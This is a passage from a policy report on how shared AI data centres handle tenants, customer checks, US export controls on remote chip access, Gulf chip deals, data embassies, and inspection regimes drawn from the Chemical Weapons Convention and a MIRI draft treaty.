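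The split seems workable with those precautions, but it does not prevent O from stopping A's jobs too often or for bad reasons. Only the contract can deal with that.

### Checks on customers

Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024, and their main proposal was to make compute providers intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They compare this with the way airlines verify passengers' identities and banks check customers for money laundering. They gave providers four functions:

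- A securer protects models, data and infrastructure from theft and attack.
- A record keeper tracks how much computing each customer uses.
- A verifier checks who the customers are, along with some of what they do.
- An enforcer refuses or withdraws computing when a customer breaks the rules.

The United States came closest to requiring such checks. Under Executive Order 14110, the paper's main example, the government planned to make providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers using frontier-scale computing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its proposed rules on identifying customers. The EU's AI Act puts its duties for large models on the companies that develop them, not on those that only rent out the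 machines.

Operators have adopted more of the proposal through their own terms. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the centre responsible for the security of Isambard-AI's infrastructure and users responsible for their own data and programs. The university also keeps records of use, relies on users' answers in its due diligence, and can suspend users who seem to be breaking the terms. Empire AI, an American research consortium, requires principal investigators to certify that every user belongs to a member institution and is domiciled in the United States. To comply with export law, it also bans remote access from listed countries. These are public research machines, however, and a commercial operator has more reason to avoid questions that might drive away a large customer.

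The four functions are also awkward for an operator that competes with its tenant. If SpaceX kept detailed records of Anthropic's computing at Colossus II, it would learn roughly when Anthropic was training a new model and how large the run was. SpaceX would also be checking its own training of Grok. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's use of its own machines, which would require someone else to do the checking.

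Security also conflicts with verification, because an operator that cannot see into a job cannot verify much about it. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job, such as which data it used, while keeping the rest secret. In 2024 they thought this needed further research. At least one large provider, CoreWeave, still seems to lack the groundwork, since its system is unfinished.

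### How the EU shares out its machines

European public supercomputers have older and more formal rules about users, mainly because several governments pay for each machine. EuroHPC, the joint body that owns JUPITER, controls a share of the computing time on the machines it helps to fund. According to IT4Innovations, a Czech centre that hosts one of the machines, EuroHPC offered 35 percent of the capacity of its smaller systems and up to 50 percent of its larger ones in 2025.

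Researchers from universities, public authorities and companies can apply for this time if they are based in an EU country or one associated with certain EU programmes, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. A committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals for regular access on scientific and technical excellence. The 2026 call had deadlines in March and September, and allocations last one year, according to LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland.

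The centre that hosts the machine then opens the account. In Slovenia, support staff copy the user's public key to an identity server, according to HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*. Such a key works until someone removes it, unless staff set an expiry date, whereas Bristol's certificate expires within half a day. The host centre can therefore withdraw an account in practice, whoever awarded the computing time.

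AI gigafactories are the EU's planned next step, and are meant to handle very large models from development to large-scale use. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which is in force, sets their rules. The EU may pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and participating states have to at least match its contribution. A consortium, which can include private companies, pays the rest and runs the site.

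Public funders get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU paid 17 percent of the cost of 100,000 chips and the states together paid another 17 percent, they could use about 34,000 chips between them, and the consortium could use the other 66,000. The EU's share is for users in member states and associated countries. It is free for public bodies and for smaller companies' own innovation work.

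The regulation restricts or excludes consortium members from outside the participating states when their involvement would harm the EU's security or strategic interests. The Council of the European Union (2025) reported that negotiators had strengthened these safeguards. Companies from a country that has signed a cooperation agreement with the EU are exempt in principle. Users from outside the EU must meet the same conditions as outside members. A public governance body, made up of the European Commission and the funding states, must also approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests.

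The regulation does not specify who decides whether an agreement might raise concerns. If the consortium decides, it has a commercial reason to find none. The host must submit a yearly audit report, but the report covers only the use of the EU's share of computing time, so in the example it would leave out most of the chips. Each site's hosting agreement must also allow the EU effective scrutiny, which may fill the gap if the drafters are strict.

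The article on gigafactories has no procedure for removing an admitted user or for cutting one off in an emergency. It leaves the detailed conditions of access to the hosting agreements, so any such procedure may differ from site to site.

### A tenant that sublets to a stranger

Suppose A needs only 50,000 of its 60,000 chips and rents the other 10,000 to company C, which O has never heard of. C's engineers log in through A's identity system. Under federated identity, A vouches for the engineers, so O sees only valid users from A. O can tell that somebody is training a model on those chips, but not who.

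Operators can hold tenants responsible for their customers. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Nscale, which rents out GPUs, makes customers responsible for whether their end users follow its rules. The University of Bristol is stricter and lets a project create sub-accounts only for employees of organisations named on the grant. Holding the tenant responsible lets O sue it, but does not identify whom O should block. If state E's export licence bars C from using the chips, O may first hear about it from E.

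O could instead require A to name C before its first login. C's engineers would then get their own IDs, and C's 10,000 chips would become a separate tenancy. The separation matters most in an emergency. Without it, O would have to block all of A's accounts to be sure of cutting off C, or ask A to cut off C and hope that A acts quickly.

A may object that its list of customers is a trade secret, especially if O also develops AI models. An independent checker could examine C and tell O only whether C passed. That adds another organisation for everyone to trust, but it seems better than giving a competitor the list or letting strangers use the machines unchecked.

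C may have customers of its own, and O cannot check everyone who types a question into a chatbot that runs on its chips. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to customers who can decide what runs on the hardware, particularly those who use very large amounts of computing, and leave out people who only use a finished model. Under those rules, O needs to know about C and anyone else C allows to control the chips. C could still run a job for someone else under its own name, and an identity check at login would not reveal that.

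## Nationality rules for staff, users and chips

Suppose company C, the stranger renting 10,000 of A's chips, turns out to have a Chinese parent. Renting to C may then breach export law, which is a more serious problem for O than a badly worded lease. In the examples below, state E, which licensed the chips, has US laws. Those laws apply to most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, because nearly all the makers depend on American designs, software or tools.

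### The chip, the knowledge and the remote user

Export law can control transferring a chip, sharing the technical knowledge behind it, or using it remotely. A person may need a licence for one of these activities but not another.

Sending a chip from the United States to H is an export. Sending it on to a third country is a re-export, and handing it to another company inside H is an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can require a licence for each. Until November 2026 it required one for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also required one for advanced chips going anywhere in the world if they were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran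 or North Korea.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on goods with both civilian and military uses, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens in the United States. This is called a deemed export. A release in H to a citizen of a third country is a deemed re-export. American citizens, permanent residents, and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign nationals.

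Most work in a data hall does not release controlled technology. A technician who swaps an accelerator learns how it fits into the server, but not how to design or manufacture one, which is the knowledge that the controls on AI chips mainly protect. But if the manufacturer's engineer opens confidential circuit diagrams to trace a fault and the technician reads them over his shoulder, the engineer may have made a deemed re-export.

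For years, these rules largely did not cover remote use. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside them because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. However, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that a login can itself be an export if it lets the user read controlled technology.

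### What a trusted data centre had to promise

In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. Once BIS approved a buyer, exporters could send it chips without a new licence for each shipment. Data centres in restricted countries could not apply, and the host government had to give the United States assurances about safe use, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). In January 2025, BIS added detailed guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

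| Subject | Rule of October 2024 | Guidelines of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Site security | A description of guards, monitoring and access limits at every location | No windows in server areas; constant patrols, or sensors with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | A policy on which employees may enter or log in; possible bans on people who work for blacklisted organisations | A vetting plan for everyone with access to the building or its systems |
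| Customers | A list of current and potential customers, then an updated list every six months | No use by the armed forces or intelligence services of restricted countries |
| Logs | A plan for logging and monitoring; six-monthly reports on how the chips were in use | Usage logs, and records kept for five years |
| Moving chips | Within the country, only to another approved site of the same company | For companies approved in several countries, 60 days' notice before moving chips between them |
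| Inspection | Visits by American officials | A yearly outside audit as well |

The guidelines sorted staff by their past employers and did not mention citizenship. Anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence service of a restricted country needed an escort to enter. Anyone who had worked for a private company from one of these countries needed extra vetting of any continuing ties. The rules could therefore let a Chinese citizen who had only ever worked in Paris enter unescorted but require an escort for a French citizen who had once worked for a Chinese ministry.

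The main penalties for breaking the promises were loss of approved status and refusal of further chips or licences. These would hurt an operator that was still building, but they would not stop installed chips from running.

BIS removed the programme in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirm. Chavez had found no data centre that appeared to have joined by October 2025, and he suggested that the requirements may have been too strict or that governments preferred to negotiate separate deals. The programme is therefore good evidence of what American officials wanted from a foreign operator, but it doesn't show whether an operator could deliver it.

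### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the remote-access rule

The January 2025 guidelines were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies, and it put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

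The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the old rule had not been repealed. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule that Congress should have received, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains. Exporters had to decide for themselves how seriously to take requirements that the government had said it would not enforce.

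The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and brings remote use under export law. It is an interim rule, open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the invented facility used H100s, the limit would be less than one percent of its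 capacity, and C's 10,000 chips would be more than 13 times the limit.

O cannot avoid the limit by dividing C's work among several sites, because BIS adds up the computing of linked data centres. BIS also counts computing that a customer from any country uses to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. The limit applies even though the chips arrived before C did. If O later starts providing this much computing to a restricted company, it needs permission for the change of use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

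These rules depend on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese citizen who works for an American laboratory does not count towards the limit, while a Canadian who works for a Chinese company does.

The rule also weakens A's case for keeping its customers secret from O. A supplier has to ask O who owns or controls the data centre's customers, and if O cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. O therefore needs A's answer before it can buy more chips. An independent checker who saw A's list might satisfy A and O, but it is unclear whether BIS would accept the checker's assurance.

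BIS may have gone beyond its legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers but does not explicitly mention remote access, as Senator Dave McCormick's office (2025) pointed out when he and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to add it. The House of Representatives passed its version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July, and WilmerHale still called it "proposed" in mid-November. Even if it passes, it may leave gaps. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

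WilmerHale points out that BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. Any company challenging the new rule will surely quote this. BIS also maintains that its controls have covered some of these rentals since 2023, for instance where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks them as a ban that nobody had noticed. A challenge might well succeed, but few operators may want to sue BIS when they still need it to approve their next shipment.

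Support inside the government also seems uneven. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue it. Meanwhile, Washington has eased exports of physical chips. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A Chinese company could therefore be allowed to own a chip in Shanghai while the owner of an identical chip in H needs a licence to rent it to that company.

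### Four deals in the Gulf

Large campuses in the Gulf have relied on separately negotiated terms, and Chavez compares four cases. The two in the UAE are Microsoft's cloud inside G42's data centre and Stargate UAE. The other two are in Saudi Arabia, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Nvidia each have an agreement with Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The table describes all four as of October 2025.

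| Project | Who operates it | What the United States keeps | What the host state keeps | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft runs the cloud, G42 the building | Export licences, and a binding agreement between the companies | The building, through G42 | Text of the agreement |
| Stargate UAE | American firms are to run the AI systems, G42 the facilities | Export licences, and a joint partnership of the two governments | The site, through G42 | Detailed security conditions and how anyone would enforce them |
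| AWS and Humain | AWS runs the cloud, Humain its own models | Ordinary export controls | Ownership of Humain | Who owns and runs the building |
| Nvidia and Humain | Humain | Ordinary export controls | Everything from the building to the software | Export licence and its conditions |

Microsoft's agreement with G42 is the most developed. A joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter, and G42 has to screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than relying on an Emirati court. But the agreement seems to cover only the machines that Microsoft operates, so G42 could run other systems nearby under looser rules.

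The Commerce Department has since approved more chips. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had received licences for additional Nvidia chips in the UAE, equivalent to about 60,400 older A100 chips. In the same month, the department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish in detail. AWS and Humain announced plans for up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh, but they do not appear to have publicly confirmed who will own the building. The Microsoft agreement still seems to be unpublished, and Stargate UAE does not seem to have opened yet.

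The November 2026 rule affects all four deals, though lawyers describe its effect on the UAE differently. Holland & Knight reports a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster and Katten list five other countries as newly covered: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered recipients in those five are exempt if someone files regular reports. The exemption again depends on the nationality of the company, not its engineers.

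Chavez doubts that licences give the US government much lasting control. Officials can use them to set conditions and refuse future shipments, but learn little from them about how an operator uses its machines from day to day. He also warns that an operator could expand gradually, adding a few thousand chips or a building at a time, until the site is much larger than the one American officials assessed. The preliminary agreement with the UAE reportedly allows up to 500,000 chips a year, so a few thousand more would be easy to overlook.

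In an emergency, who runs the cloud probably matters more than the licence. Where Microsoft or AWS runs it, an American company can stop jobs through the control plane, but at the site that Humain runs by itself, the United States would have to ask Humain to stop them.

### Whether nationality identifies the dangerous people

Chavez expected American licences for both Gulf states to ban Chinese personnel, which would be stricter than the January 2025 guidelines. Such a ban makes sense if nationality predicts who will steal or sabotage, if employers can check nationality reliably, and if turning people away costs less than vetting them individually.

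Nationality may help predict who is a security risk, because a government has more power over its own citizens. It can threaten their relatives, seize their property or order them to help, and China's intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with its agencies. There are also cases such as that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing the company's AI secrets.

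But a passport is a poor measure of that hold. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. Prosecutors also accused Ding of secretly working with two companies in China while he worked at Google. Individual vetting is meant to uncover ties like these, but evidently nobody found them in time.

Excluding staff by nationality can leave most of the insider risk in place, even if citizens of restricted countries are much more likely to help a foreign state. Suppose an employer has 2,000 staff, including 100 citizens of restricted countries, and that one in 1,000 of these citizens would help a foreign state, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else. The expected number of people who would help is then 0.1 among the 100 and 0.19 among the other 1,900. Dismissing the 100 removes about a third of the risk, though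 nearly all of them were harmless. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for AI data centres. A state that wants the model weights would also notice the ban and start recruiting among the 1,900.

Nationality rules appeal to guards and compliance officers largely because nationality is easier to check than loyalty. But a passport proves one citizenship without ruling out others. No worldwide register of citizenship exists, so A mostly has to ask people which citizenships they hold. American employers must also be careful how they ask. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had required unnecessary documents from permanent residents. Companies are harder to check than people because a Chinese owner can hide behind several holding companies in other countries.

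The ban also saves A little on vetting. In this example, A still has to vet the remaining 1,900 people, so its vetting work falls by only five percent. In return, A loses 100 trained staff, who may be hard to replace in a field where many of the best researchers are Chinese.

A defender of the ban can reply that these 100 are the hardest to vet. If a candidate's former employers and police records are in a country that will not answer questions, or will answer dishonestly, spending more on vetting may not make it reliable. This seems right for the few people who would have custody of the weights, and A could reasonably reject anyone for those jobs whose history it cannot confirm. But the reason would be the missing history, so A should also reject a French citizen who spent ten years in the same country. For everyone else, nationality seems useful mainly as a reason to ask more questions.

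### A dual national and a travelling engineer

A employs an engineer with Lebanese and French passports. Lebanon is one of the restricted countries. Whether her Lebanese nationality matters depends on her work and which rule applies.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing someone controlled chip designs counts as a release to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If a woman was born Lebanese and later became French, the release is to France. If she was born French and acquired Lebanese citizenship last year, the release is to Lebanon and may need a licence, even though she could have the same two passports and the same ties in both cases. The separate American rules on military technology avoid this inconsistency by counting every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, which is stricter but excludes more harmless people.

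None of this should matter for her ordinary work, because training A's model does not require the chip's designs and the November rule depends on where A is headquartered. Under the old guidelines, she could have entered the hall without an escort unless she had worked for the Lebanese state, even for a year as a ministry clerk. But if E's licence simply bans "nationals of restricted countries", a cautious O will keep her out. Before signing, O should ask E whether the ban covers people with a second passport and whether it applies to logging in as well as entering, so that the decision isn't left to a security guard or an administrator.

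Suppose a fault stops part of the cluster and the only engineer who understands it works for the manufacturer in E. She needs a visa for H and a place on O's entry list. The spare accelerators in her luggage and any controlled designs on her laptop are exports from E, even if nobody in H sees the designs. Some exceptions cover travellers' tools and one-for-one replacements, but O should find out in advance which ones apply. Before she explains the repair to O's technicians, she should know their nationalities, because what she tells them may be a deemed re-export.

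If this engineer were a Chinese citizen, a ban on Chinese personnel would keep her out, even though she already knows the technical secrets it would protect. Her employer would have needed any deemed-export licence when it first taught her the designs. The risk that she might copy weights or damage the machines could still justify the ban, but two escorts in the hall already reduce that risk. She could instead guide an approved technician by video, if the hall's rules allow a camera and it shows nothing confidential.

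Sending the broken chips to a workshop in a neighbouring country is no easier. If E required 60 days' notice, as the 2025 guidelines did for some companies, and eight of A's chips failed every day, about 480 would be waiting before the first one left. O would do better to keep spare chips in H, along with at least two engineers who already have visas and clearances, so that night repairs do not have to wait for an export lawyer in another time zone.

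## Entry by host-state officials and international inspectors

Company O cannot turn away a police officer with a valid warrant, though it can refuse entry to an engineer whose nationality is excluded by the terms of a licence. If the warrant covers laboratory A's servers, the officer may take them away with the weights on them, regardless of the terms of A's lease.

The host state can promise to treat the data centre as inviolable, which means that its officials may not enter without the occupant's consent. Embassies have this protection under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, and international organisations usually get it through an agreement with their host state. Some governments now want the same protection for computers.

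### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or a separate part of one, where a state keeps data or runs systems on another state's territory under special legal protection. Estonia agreed the first with Luxembourg in 2017, ten years after cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, as Nighat (2026) recounts in *Data embassies*. Nobody knew whether a court would treat servers as an embassy under the Vienna Convention, and Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question by relying on the convention.

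Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia is printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. Luxembourg rents Estonia a dedicated space in working order, and Estonia owns the equipment. Under Article 3, no Luxembourg official, whether from the police, army, courts or administration, may enter without approval from Estonia's authorised representative. Nobody may search or seize the premises. Article 4 obliges Luxembourg to protect the space as well as it protects its own.

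Article 3 has one exception, which lets Luxembourg presume that Estonia consents to entry in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The Vienna Convention has no such exception for embassies, where firefighters must in principle wait for permission. The wording is closer to the separate 1963 convention on consulates. The exception suits a building full of electrical equipment, but it does not specify who judges whether there is an emergency, so in practice the officials at the door will decide. It also includes no procedure for checking the racks after the officials leave.

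The phrase "other emergencies" could be read either as limited to events like fires and floods or as covering more. If a program inside the premises were attacking a hospital's computers, Luxembourg could argue that people were in danger and that somebody had to stop the attack at once. Estonia could reply that the exception is for protecting the building and the people near it.

Under Articles 5 and 6, the equipment inside is immune from every form of legal process, and all the stored data counts as Estonian state archives. Luxembourg may not restrict the premises' communications, so it would breach the agreement if it cut the data cable from outside. But according to the government's explanatory note, the agreement gives individuals no immunity, so the police could stop Estonia's administrator as she left the building.

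Article 7 forbids Estonia to use the premises for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law, but Luxembourg has no right to inspect them. If Luxembourg suspected misuse, it would have to negotiate and then ask for arbitration under Article 8. Each state has two months to name an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose a third who is a national of neither. If the tribunal is incomplete after three months, either state can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill the empty seats, so a three-month training run could be over before the tribunal first met. The tribunal's decision is final, but Article 8 sets no deadline for it and provides no faster procedure for emergencies.

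Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Even then, Luxembourg may hand over the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative.

These terms seem reasonable for government records, which give the host little to fear. According to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, the site can also run the state's most critical services. A frontier AI model would be different, because the host might have good reason to want to know what the model was doing.

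Inviolability also binds only the state that grants it. Nighat notes that drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in West Asia in March 2026, and no agreement with a host state would have prevented the strikes.

### Newer plans for computing under foreign law

Monaco also opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. India and the UAE are exploring data embassies in each other's territory as part of a partnership that also covers AI computing, according to EnterpriseAM's *How it works*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* warns that hosting brings a state investment but also exposes it to political, legal and security risks.

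The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a framework for states that want to negotiate such arrangements, covering political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules. The framework is non-binding and is meant to support agreements between states, not replace them.

The framework covers several matters that the 2017 agreement omits. Both sides would strictly define when the host may request access or data, and would log every request. An independent body, such as a joint commission, would regularly review audit results and readings from the machines. Confidential computing would protect sensitive work, and the guest state could use end-to-end encryption without giving an intermediary the keys. The World Economic Forum also suggests time-limited protections so that the host cannot take back capacity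 when its own demand rises.

A joint commission could give the host some reassurance without letting its police into the data hall. But the framework has no rule on when officials may enter in an emergency, whereas the 2017 agreement at least attempts one. The framework recommends that operators have tested incident plans but leaves the details to the parties, so two states could follow all its advice and still disagree about when officials may enter.

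A host can also offer protection through its own legislation. A Bahraini law lets foreign states apply their own laws to designated cloud services. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would go further, with three kinds of protected data centre, or hub. The table draws on O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

| Hub | Who operates it | Whose law governs the data | Protection from Saudi officials |
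|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government's | Entry only for critical threats such as fire or a national emergency |
| Extended | An approved company | The partner government's | Unclear in the draft |
| Virtual | An approved provider registered in Saudi Arabia | The customer's home state's | No special privileges; officials may intervene to protect national interests |

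Staff at a private hub would also have immunities, which staff at the Estonian site lack. Pinsent Masons notes that a separate agreement between the two governments would set the limits of these immunities. But the hub's emergency exception looks wider than Luxembourg's, because a national emergency, unlike a fire in the building, could be a war or an uprising hundreds of kilometres away.

Because Laboratory A is a company, it could not have its own private hub and would probably have to use an extended or virtual hub, where the protection is weaker or uncertain. In a virtual hub, a court in A's home state could order the provider to produce or preserve A's data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce a final order. This arrangement determines which foreign court can issue orders about the data, but it does not prevent local officials from entering the data hall.

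The Saudi cabinet could also cancel an arrangement on national security grounds or if diplomatic relations ended. According to O'Connell, the privileges would in some cases then continue for a defined transition period so that the guest could wind down its operations or move its data. Estonia would have two years if Luxembourg ended their agreement.

The Saudi regulator, CST, invited comments on the draft from 14 April to 14 May 2025 (CST, 2025). The World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026, and CMS's undated guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, says it has not been enacted. There seem to have been no reports of its adoption since.

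### Site bans at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an example of an international organisation that controls entry to its own site. The site covers about 620 hectares, 515 in France and 105 in Switzerland. Both states have recognised it as inviolable, so CERN needs its own rules on who may enter.

*Operational Circular No.02* (2015) sets the rules for entering the fenced parts of the CERN site. The French text, *Circulaire opérationnelle no 2*, lists the categories of people who may enter, and anyone else needs special authorisation from the Director-General. People must use designated entry points and normally carry a CERN card. Goods must go to one of two reception buildings rather than directly to the recipient, unless the Director-General allows an exception.

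CERN's Security Service applies these rules and enforces site bans, according to its mandate. It also manages locks and keys, analyses camera recordings after an incident, and is the main contact for the French and Swiss police.

A site ban lets an organisation keep someone out without waiting for a prosecution. At a shared AI data centre, the ban should also cover remote access, because a banned researcher could still copy files from home if her accounts stayed open. O's guards and administrators should therefore receive the order at the same time. The ban should also have an end date or a right of appeal, especially if O competes with her employer. Otherwise O could damage a rival's project by finding reasons to ban its best engineers.

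An inspector is harder to ban, because if O could exclude her on its own authority, it could do so whenever she was about to find something. The treaty authorising her visit should therefore let O object to an inspector in advance, or demand a replacement for misconduct, provided that someone is still available to carry out the visit.

### How inspectors visit secret sites

Chemical companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets a member state demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The inspectors might see industrial secrets or military equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention therefore provides for managed access, under which the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over how much they may see.

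Part X of the convention's Verification Annex allows the inspected state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. The state may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all ("random selective access"). In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

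In return, an inspected state that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, a company might cover a reactor's control panel but let inspectors test the drains beneath the reactor, so that they can find out whether it made nerve agent without learning the company's recipe.

The INF Treaty of 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. The inspectors watched the plant gates to check that no banned missiles came out. The treaty calls this continuous monitoring.

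These inspectors could also travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant for leisure if their host-state escorts gave permission, and the host could insist on sending an escort with them. These rules let the inspectors live fairly normal lives while keeping them from using weekend trips to visit nearby military bases.

The Votkinsk missile plant is a useful precedent for inspecting bulky items such as cooling equipment and racks of chips. Inspectors there could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage. A guard at a data centre has to check everyone, because a two-terabyte model fits on a drive in a coat pocket. Looking at the drive reveals nothing, but a visitor could take the weights by swapping it for an identical one. A photograph of a screen could also reveal a valuable training method.

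Inspectors' legal privileges limit searches of what they carry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may check inspectors' equipment, but their papers are inviolable. A treaty for data centres should define papers narrowly enough to exclude memory cards.

Chemical evidence also lasts longer than evidence of computing. A factory that made nerve agent last month may still have traces in its pipes, but a training job that stopped yesterday may leave only logs and checkpoints, which the operator can erase. Managed access lets the inspected state log off its computers, which protects secrets at a chemical plant but could hide the activity the inspector has come to check at a data centre.

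The convention also offers little experience of confrontations between inspectors and hosts. No member state appears ever to have demanded a challenge inspection. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits, but mostly to sites that the host has declared and expects them to see.

### The MIRI draft and its limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has written rules specifically for AI chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes them in an example of what governments might agree to. The draft stresses that it was not written by experts in international law and that its numbers are guesses.

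The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, including the frontier training that A and laboratory B want to do. It would also ban further training of an existing model (post-training) above 10²³ operations. A shared data centre could still run permitted models under supervision. A new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would send the inspectors.

Article V would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a facility that its government has declared to the agency. Each government would have 120 days to find and move such clusters. It would then update a register of every chip at least every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, except in an emergency. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction. Since about eight of A's chips fail each day, O would need either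 an inspector on site or enough locked storage to hold the broken chips until an inspector came.

Article VII provides for continuous checks on how declared clusters are used. The agency could send inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or put monitoring devices on the chips. It could also have the operator declare each job, and could then rerun some of them at its own facility to see whether the results match. Rerunning a job would provide strong evidence, but the agency would need the tenant's code and data.

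The agency could also slow the links between chips. Since inference depends less on these links than training does, a well-chosen limit might make a large training run impractical without affecting customers' requests. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the machines off, and inspectors or an approved device would continually check that they stayed off.

Under Article X, the agency could also make challenge inspections at suspected sites. The rules differ in several ways from those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

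| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours | A majority of the 15-member Executive Council must approve it |
| Time | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours from arrival in the country until access to the site | Access within 24 hours of the agency's call |
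| Who is on the team | States can reject inspectors when they receive the list, not once an inspection has begun | The inspected state and the state that asked must both approve the team |
| Exits | Inspectors may check goods vehicles, but not people or private cars | Officials may check anyone and any vehicle leaving |
| Number | No yearly limit | At most 20 a year in each country, unless the council changes the limit |

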